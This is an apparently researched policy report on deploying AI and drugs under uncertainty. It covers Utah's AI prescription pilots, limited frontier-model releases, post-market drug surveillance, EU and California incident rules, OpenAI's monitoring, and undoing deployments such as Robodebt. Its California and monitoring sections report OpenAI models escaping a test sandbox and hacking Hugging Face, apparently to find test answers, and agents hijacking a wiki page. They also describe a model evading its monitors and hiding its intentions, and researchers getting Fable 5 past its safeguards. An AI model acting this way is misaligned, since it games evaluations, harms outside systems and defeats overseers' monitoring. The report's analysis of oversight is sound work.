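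The size of each phase was fixed in advance, without a defined standard for leaving it. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but its section on case review gives no score that Doctronic must reach. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase, but did not define the term.

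Utah did better with its second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

These thresholds are clear, but 250 requests is a small sample. To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97%, which is below the standard, would still pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine. The second phase is stricter, but by then patients receive the drugs before a doctor has looked at the request.

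Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

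By Legion's standard, Doctronic would fail at 91% and come close to passing at 97%. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the 91% figure but not lower it. A fairer method would also send the second doctor a random sample of the renewals the first approved.

On the other hand, requiring 98% agreement may be too strict. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical board, says that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors agree on only about nine renewals in ten, a system as good as either of them would fail a 98% test. Agreement may be higher for Legion's narrower list of drugs, but Utah should measure how often doctors agree with each other before deciding what score to require of the software.

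When Doctronic's system referred a prescription renewal to a doctor instead of approving it, the doctor considered the referral overly cautious 31% of the time. Unnecessary referrals delay patients but are usually less dangerous than wrong approvals. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the earlier results will no longer apply to the system in use, and the company should have to repeat at least part of the first phase.

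A doctor's agreement with the system does not prove that a patient is safe, because the reviewers judged the renewals using information that the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might also miss it and approve the renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which could catch some of these omissions. In a later presentation to the medical board, the state's list of improvements to the pilot included better access to records, the removal of one drug from the list of eligible drugs, and an outside check of Doctronic's data.

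The first phase is also much too small to assess each drug. The list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients average just over one per drug, and the 1,250 patients in the first two phases average between six and seven. Even if Utah pooled every drug and no patient suffered a serious reaction, the upper bound on the rate of serious reactions would be 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250. These bounds assume that someone follows up with the patients. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated after about three months that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, which is weaker evidence than contacting every patient would provide.

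The same update acknowledged that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. A good comparison may be harder to arrange by then. Utah could have offered the service to counties in random order and compared how often patients ran out of their medicine in counties with and without it.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of it from news reports, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it does not help decide when doctors should stop reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians told the board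 that clear responsibility and robust oversight must come before any reduction in review.

Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after the pilot began, though the company had expected to move to full automation soon. To Utah's credit, the timetable did not force an early expansion. But Fierce Healthcare also reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires them to check every case. The agreement lets the office's director amend the protocol in writing, so this may be a permitted change. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review about 100 cases instead of 1,000. A disagreement that occurs in 1% of cases would then have about a 37% chance of not appearing in the review.

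AI prescribing in Utah has also expanded through additional pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that there were four by October, and that the state had asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello warned that approving one use of AI in health care often leads quickly to a much larger role than anyone first intended. A cap on each company's patients does not limit how many people AI systems treat in total. If the state wants the first pilot to inform later decisions, it needs to cap the total number of patients across all similar systems, at least until that pilot has produced results.

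### Limited releases of frontier models

AI companies have also released their most capable models to selected customers first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic restricted access because the model was unusually good at hacking. The program let Anthropic learn about risks and gave defenders a head start. That head start would be a good reason for a limited release even if nobody learned anything about the model.

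Anthropic could learn from the defenders' experience how useful the model was for finding flaws, but much less about how often criminals would misuse it, because it had chosen customers who were unlikely to be criminals. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic does not appear to have published a test beforehand for when to end the restrictions on Mythos-class models.

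OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol was shorter. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026), OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It planned a general release within weeks but did not specify any result the model had to achieve first.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the participants' names with the government, and told Roytburg and Nolan that officials gave feedback on the names. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer.

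The government tested Sol as well as clearing customers. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House then cleared the launch. OpenAI set the general release for July 9, after a preview of 13 days. That may be long enough for experts to find a serious weakness in the safeguards, and for customers to find out whether the safeguards block legitimate work, which OpenAI said it wanted to learn. It is too short to reveal much about slower effects.

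Critics objected to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said the government was using existing powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an informal licensing system with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or an appeal process, a rejected company cannot show that officials treated it unfairly. The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models earlier that month. In the government's defence, it was still developing the review process that President Trump had ordered on June 2, and the model's hacking abilities had advanced quickly. Those circumstances can justify improvising once, but they are a poor reason to improvise again for the next model.

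OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Its main complaint was that restricted access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks. Published criteria would address much of Iwry and Ball's objections but only part of OpenAI's complaint, because even a fair test can delay a useful product.

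Such criteria are possible for a model like Sol, but the rule of three would be a poor guide to the pass mark. If testers make 300 attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of similar attempts. But attackers can make millions of attempts, learn from each failure and share whatever works. A better criterion would specify how much time and skill the testers must have, what they must fail to achieve, and how quickly the company must close any gap found after release.

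## Monitoring after release: the record in medicine and in AI

Drug trials are too small and too short to reveal every harm, so regulators approve drugs expecting to learn more once patients are taking them. Medicine therefore has the longest record of monitoring products released with admitted uncertainty about their effects. This monitoring has protected patients only when the right people saw the data and had to act on it. Some kinds of monitoring could never have revealed a harm that nobody had thought of.

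### How often new drugs turn out to have new risks

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal over safety, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or an official safety communication. Because the researchers started from a complete list of approvals, they could calculate the rate of safety events, which isn't possible from the known cases of AI failure.

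Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the other 120 were warnings, which let doctors keep prescribing the drug but with more care or to fewer patients. A deployment rule that only allows leaving a system alone or switching it off would lack the response that drug regulators use most. For a benefits system, the equivalent of a warning might be to bring back human checks for one type of claim.

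Among the drugs that had an event, the median time to the first event was 4.2 years, and a quarter took six years or more. Monitoring that stopped after two years would have missed at least three quarters of the first events. AI systems change much faster than that, so finding a harm that takes four years to appear would require following the people who used the system and recording which versions they used.

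The rate also depends on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and reports a later safety action for 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added to the ordinary warnings on the label, a type of change that Downing and colleagues did not count. Six of the drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

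In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to require safety studies after approval. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), looked for an effect of the law among 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 20.7% of the drugs it approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those it approved afterward. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the later drugs may have been safer, or the FDA may have found fewer of their problems.

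The evidence on timing is slightly more encouraging. Among drugs with an action in the first five years, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. But Doernberg and colleagues found no clear difference in timing across all the drugs after adjusting for drug type. In a later group of approvals, drugs with a required safety study reached their first action in about a third of the time other drugs took. The FDA requires these studies when it already suspects a risk, so the studies may not fully explain the difference.

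### Passive and active surveillance

In passive surveillance, the regulator waits for doctors, patients or companies to report harm. In active surveillance, someone looks for it by contacting a defined group of users or searching their records. Passive surveillance is cheap and covers everybody, but most people who are harmed never file a report.

Suppose a system harms each user with probability p, and a fraction r of those harms reaches the regulator. The rule of three then applies to reported harms, which occur at a rate of pr. To have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, the regulator needs about

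n = 3/(pr)

users, which is 1/r times as many as if everyone reported. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000:

| Share of harms reported (r) | Users needed for a 95% chance of one report | People harmed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 6 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 30 |
| 5% | 600,000 | 60 |
| 1% | 3,000,000 | 300 |

The number of people harmed is 3/r however rare the harm is, and it rises when reporting is poor. A rarer harm makes the regulator wait longer.

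A single report rarely persuades anyone. If the regulator acts only after three reports, and people report 5% of harms, the system must reach about 1.26 million users for a 95% chance of three reports. By then, the system will have harmed about 126 people.

Reports are also hard to interpret when they do arrive. If a newspaper covers a faulty benefits system and claimants become twice as likely to complain, complaints may rise from 40 a month to 80 even though the system makes as many mistakes as before. The regulator also needs to know how many people used the system and how often the same harm happens without it.

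Active surveillance avoids the reporting problem. A regulator that checks on 30,000 users and finds every harm among them has the same chance of detecting the one-in-10,000 harm as one that waits for reports from 600,000 users at a 5% reporting rate. But the regulator will find only the harms it checks for. If it surveys people about late payments, it will not learn that the software has discouraged others from applying at all.

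A passive reporting system can detect a harm that nobody listed in advance if its form allows free-text answers and the person affected notices the harm and connects it with the product. ChatGPT's users noticed that a version of GPT-4o was flattering them, but it took researchers with hospital records to show that the Epic sepsis model performed poorly. A rule for systems with unforeseeable effects needs both user reports and active studies of this kind, since each can miss harms that the other finds.

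Companies can spend money meeting a legal duty to monitor and still not produce useful evidence about safety. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examines 24 studies that Korean regulators had required. None had a comparison group, so none could show whether patients on the drug did worse than similar patients without it. In one study, 40% of patients had an adverse event, but the study could not show whether that rate was unusually high.

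### Required studies that companies did not finish

Companies don't always complete the postapproval studies they owe. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010, according to The Rheumatologist. After five to six years, 54% were complete, 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% had not started.

FDA officials disputed this account, as Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. By their count, 88% of required studies were progressing on schedule. They also objected that the 20% included studies that had ended early or that the FDA had released companies from doing, and that Woloshin and colleagues had mixed legal requirements with voluntary commitments.

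Both sides could be largely right. A study with an eight-year timetable can be on schedule after five years without having produced a result, and some delays have good reasons. But in either case, patients taking the drug in year five do so without the study's findings. For a deployment rule, the number of people who will use the system before the study produces results is a more useful measure than whether the study is on schedule. A regulator can limit that number by tying the size of the deployment to the study's progress.

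The FDA has been able to fine companies for missing these requirements since 2007. Ten years later, Woloshin and colleagues knew of no case where it had, and Mezher found only one warning letter on the subject since 2012. The agency said it prefers to let companies correct themselves before it acts. That is reasonable when a trial is short of patients, but a company that expects bad news from a study has little reason to hurry if being late has no consequences.

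Woloshin and colleagues suggested imposing the fines and basing deadlines on how long similar studies had taken. They also wanted the FDA to explain publicly why it releases companies from requirements. Public explanations would help with AI too, since a regulator might otherwise quietly drop a monitoring duty once a system has become popular.

### Approval first, confirmation later

The approval of cancer drugs is a closer parallel to releasing an AI system before its effects are known. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to give a drug for a serious disease "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that seems likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

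Ian Liu and his colleagues followed up 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that after a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn and 15% were still awaiting a decision. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, judged by survival and quality of life.

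These percentages correspond to 29 conversions and 20 approvals with a confirmed benefit, so the FDA converted at least nine without that evidence. It may have had defensible reasons, because it often accepts a delay in the cancer's growth as sufficient, and a longer trial might later show an effect on survival. But a provisional standard can easily become permanent. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because later trials become harder to obtain and the drug harder to withdraw.

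Many patients also took these drugs without anyone knowing whether they prolonged life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports on 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, with evidence of longer survival for 30%, no such evidence for 33%, and an unknown effect on survival for the remaining 37%.

Some of the delay came from trials that started late. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted from accelerated to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not.

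Starting the trial early probably explains only part of this gap. Companies may be quicker to begin trials of drugs they believe in, and Tibau and colleagues found that the drugs with the largest benefits finished their trials soonest. They also had to leave out 34 approvals that still had no outcome, which would include some of the slowest. Still, starting a trial late delays its result, and a delay of nearly three years would matter even if half of it had other causes.

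Congress acted on this in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which the FDA still lists as a draft, explains how the agency intends to use the power. The trial must have:

- a completion date consistent with diligent work
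- enough progress and planning to make that date believable
- patients already enrolled.

When the FDA requires a trial to be under way before approval, it intends to withhold approval until the trial is. It makes exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event, such as an outbreak. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a company does not pursue its trial with due diligence.

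According to the guidance, trials should start early because patients have less reason to join one that might give them a placebo once the drug is on sale. In some cases, the FDA may therefore require full enrolment before approval. METR had the same difficulty when software developers refused to work without AI.

A trial set up to confirm a drug's benefit can also reveal harms. In 2020, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Tazverik, a drug for a type of lymphoma and a rare sarcoma. The required confirmatory trial for lymphoma ran at 229 sites in 15 countries. In March 2026, Ipsen withdrew the drug everywhere because patients in the trial were developing other blood cancers (Ipsen, 2026). BioSpace's *Ipsen Pulls Cancer Drug Amid Risk of Secondary Malignancies* reports that these cancers were more common among patients who received Tazverik with two other drugs than among those who received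 only the other two.

A doctor who saw one such case could easily have blamed the patient's original disease or an earlier treatment. The comparison group made the excess visible. Independent oversight also mattered, because a committee outside the company reviewed the data during the trial and told Ipsen that the risks might outweigh the benefits. Ipsen then stopped giving the drug to trial participants but kept following their health, which is sensible when a harm may appear long after exposure ends. Even with these safeguards, the process took about six years from the first approval.

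The lesson for AI is that monitoring should be a condition of release, with a comparison group already in place and an outside body able to see the results as they come in. A company that promises to design a study after launch is like the drug makers that had not started their trials.

### Monitoring AI systems in use

Published recalls of AI medical devices are not equivalent to drug safety events, because a recall requires someone to notice a fault and trace it to the device. Software that crashes or displays the wrong patient's scan will probably be recalled, but software that misses slightly more tumours than a radiologist would may never be. A device with no recalls could therefore be safe, or the hospital using it could be failing to check. Hospitals kept using the first Epic sepsis model for years after outsiders had published its failings, which suggests that even discovering a fault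 may not be enough to stop a device being used.

NIST, the United States' standards agency, has studied why monitoring is so difficult. It says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), sorts monitoring into categories and lists the gaps and open questions in each. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor at all, so a law that simply orders companies to monitor would leave many of them unsure what to do.

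A summary by the consultancy iason lists several difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release. A system's accuracy can drift as the world changes, logs may be scattered among several companies, and people change their behaviour in response to the system. Effects on society are especially hard to monitor because it is unclear what to measure and hard to trace an effect back to a widely used model. Deployers also find these effects the hardest to forecast.

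Another difficulty is getting reliable data on what the right answer was. A benefits office knows how many claims its software refused, but not how many of those refusals were wrong. Appeals are a form of passive surveillance. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, the office learns of only a tenth of these mistakes, and it probably misses more of those affecting people who find forms difficult.

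The office could instead ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of 400 refusals afresh each month, without seeing the software's answer. If 5% of refusals were wrong, the officials would find about 20, and the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of the truth. The office could then notice within a month if the error rate doubled, but not if it rose from 5% to 6%. The sample would also provide an error rate for people who never appeal, but the office would learn nothing from it about people the software had discouraged from applying.

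### The EU's monitoring duties

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 if someone has died.

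The duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so in practice they start when the high-risk rules do. The Act as adopted in 2024 set that date at August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the start to no later than December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

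The provider keeps most of the data and reports serious incidents to the authorities. It must then investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The definition of a serious incident is fairly broad, covering death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Any of these would count even if it came about in an unexpected way.

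However, the provider has to report an incident only after it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This rule suits a machine that injures a worker better than it suits the missed sepsis cases, where no single case would show that the software was the cause. The data that Article 72 requires might show this across thousands of cases, but the stated purpose of collecting it is to check that the system still complies with the Act's requirements. A company could carry out that check conscientiously without asking whether junior doctors were losing the ability to recognise sepsis.

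### California's incident reports

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or injury. CalMatters (2025) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of a published framework.

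During an internal test of hacking ability that summer, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

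Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law covers a few kinds of incident, mainly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model can also count as an incident, but not if it happens in an evaluation.

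The exclusion for evaluations makes some sense. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and requiring them to report every failure they provoke would discourage testing and overwhelm the state with paperwork. A spokesperson for the office similarly said that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But that reason no longer applies once a test affects an outsider. A rule could require developers to report any unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if it began in a test or caused no damage, so that nobody would need to forecast how bad the consequences could have been.

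The public still learned about this attack, because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, but voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a duty to disclose. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed. Mission Local dates that incident to May and reports that SB 53 did not cover it or similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

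Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's terms. The company limited them to events from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. An annual audit might not have caught a fast-moving attack, but it would have given outside auditors a right to ask what OpenAI's staff had known in May.

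SB 53 also restricts who learns about the incidents that do qualify. Developers and members of the public submit reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, only officials with "a specific need to know" may read reports on internal use. Some secrecy is justified, since a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. The first annual report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California, and will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify, the report could count zero incidents even if much went wrong that year.

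Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to toughen SB 53, The Next Web reports. Extending the list of incidents would help, but a closed list covers only the incidents lawmakers foresee. The state could add an open category for behaviour that surprised the developer and reached people or systems outside the company. This would bring in some trivial reports, but the state could reduce the burden by asking for only a short description at first.

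### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

OpenAI changed its monitoring after the attack, and its August 2026 account of the change is unusual in giving a cost. Previously, the company concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools.

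OpenAI describes a system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model processes at each step. If something looks suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

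If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good default because the activity is paused when there is doubt. Under many other monitoring schemes, the product stays in use until someone proves that it is harmful.

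Software can still do a lot in half an hour. If the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face had been spread evenly over five hours, the models would have taken 1,700 of them in 30 minutes. OpenAI also describes a pause that staff carry out manually, so the rule depends on somebody responding to the alert. A stricter rule would suspend the activity automatically and then let staff restart it.

Whether monitoring is practical depends on the number of false alarms, which is why a series of checks makes sense. As an invented example, suppose a million sessions include 100 violations. A first check that flags 95% of the violations and 1% of the harmless sessions would send staff about 10,100 alerts. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 5,000 hours. If a second check clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, staff receive about 190 alerts, nearly half of them genuine.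 However, the second check also raises the number of missed violations from five to about ten.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running of models) that it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company will not pass this cost on to customers and has not disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a quarter of all its inference, the overhead would be 5% of the total inference compute. The estimate also leaves out staff time and delayed research. Still, it shows that a leading developer considered substantial monitoring affordable when it was worried enough, so anyone who claims that continuous monitoring is impossibly expensive would need evidence.

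Part of the method relies on reading a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said does not always accurately reflect its motives. OpenAI had earlier found that this kind of monitoring can cause a model to hide its intentions, and Astra sometimes evaded its internal monitors in tests. OpenAI also checks what a model did, which is less vulnerable to these problems than checking what it wrote about its plans.

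Only OpenAI sees the results, and it can change the rules at any time. The monitors also check for misconduct by the model, so they might catch a new method of theft but are not designed to flag a model that works as intended while making its users worse at their jobs. A hospital or benefits office could copy the 30-minute rule for security breaches, but it would have to look for other harms in its own records and among the people it serves.

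That kind of monitoring may cost less than OpenAI's. If a benefits office refuses 20,000 claims a month and its officials decide 400 of them again from scratch, they recheck 2% of the refusals. The office should also budget for a comparison group and for someone independent to read the results before it dismisses the officials who know how to decide a claim.

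## Whether a deployment can be undone

Monitoring can show that a deployer should withdraw a system, but in Gans's model, withdrawing one takes no time and costs nothing. In practice, undoing a deployment means restoring or correcting the software, the data and decisions it has produced, the skills and staff that did the work before, and the habits of users. Some of these take far longer than others. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June 2026, while Australia will still be compensating people in 2028 for automated decisions it stopped making in 2019.

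### Software

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and the company can't get the copies back. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to do more safety testing. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

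OpenAI published the weights that August. It had first trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Users can modify the model after the developer has lost control of it, so this is a sensible test for an irreversible release, though it covers only the dangers the developer thought to train for.

Even when a model's weights are open, a hospital that runs it can switch off its own copy, and a regulator can order it to. But nobody can take the model away from people who ignore such an order. A rule for the hospital can treat its use of the model as reversible, while a rule for the developer has to treat publishing the weights as permanent. Having its own copy also protects the hospital if a supplier suddenly withdraws a model, as Anthropic did.

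### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive mentioned this to US officials on June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

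The next day, a Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, as Herrera and Nolan report. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not American users. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Press accounts of the order differ. Holmberg reports that the White House told Anthropic to suspend use of the models, while Roytburg and Nolan describe export controls that forced it to cut off foreign access, which is closer to the text of the order.

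Accounts of the deadline also vary, partly because a phone call preceded the letter. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Simon Willison, a programmer whose script was trying Fable 5 about once a minute, recorded that the model stopped working at 9:59 p.m. (Willison 2026).

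| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials demand by phone that Anthropic take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order, which takes effect at once |
| June 12, 9:59 p.m. | Willison's script loses access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government lets Mythos 5 return to selected US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
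| July 1 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds this down, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* rounds it up to three weeks. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message Willison received included an instruction to use one of them, Opus 4.8. Switching was probably easy for many customers. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that customers may need to check a substitute model against their validation procedures, commitments to clients and industry regulations. A hospital that had tested only Fable 5, for example, could not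 assume that Opus 4.8 would perform as well.

Customers also got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. A careful customer would have had to test both the substitute and the returned model within three weeks.

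Anthropic disputed the need for the order because its tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Whoever was right, the government and Anthropic removed a widely used hosted model within a day.

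The episode is weaker evidence about how much harm a withdrawal causes. The public had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so hardly anyone could have laid off staff or lost a skill because of it, and its predecessor was still running. The same order after three years of use would have done more damage.

Anthropic had no means of separating its users by nationality, so an order aimed at some of them cut off all of them. Other deployers should find out before release whether they can withdraw a system from one region, one group of users or one kind of task.

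### Past decisions and data

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, is a well-documented case of automated decisions that were later corrected. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. It then issued debts to people who could not explain a difference.

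Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job, claimed benefits for the second half and correctly reported no income. Averaging their income over the year would give A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden that amount every fortnight while on benefits.

Under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government continued the scheme despite legal advice against the method and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it. More monitoring would not have helped much, because the evidence already existed and nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on it.

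The government eventually refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 it paid about A$112 million more to settle a class action. A public inquiry then found new evidence, the claimants' lawyers appealed, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments to people who chose an individual assessment should start in mid-2028. Correcting the decisions will therefore have taken at least eight and a half years, about twice as long as the scheme lasted.

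The Robodebt scheme was meant to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The inquiry found that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to set up, run, suspend and wind back, according to figures the prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that the total cost to the government exceeded A$2.4 billion after the class actions.

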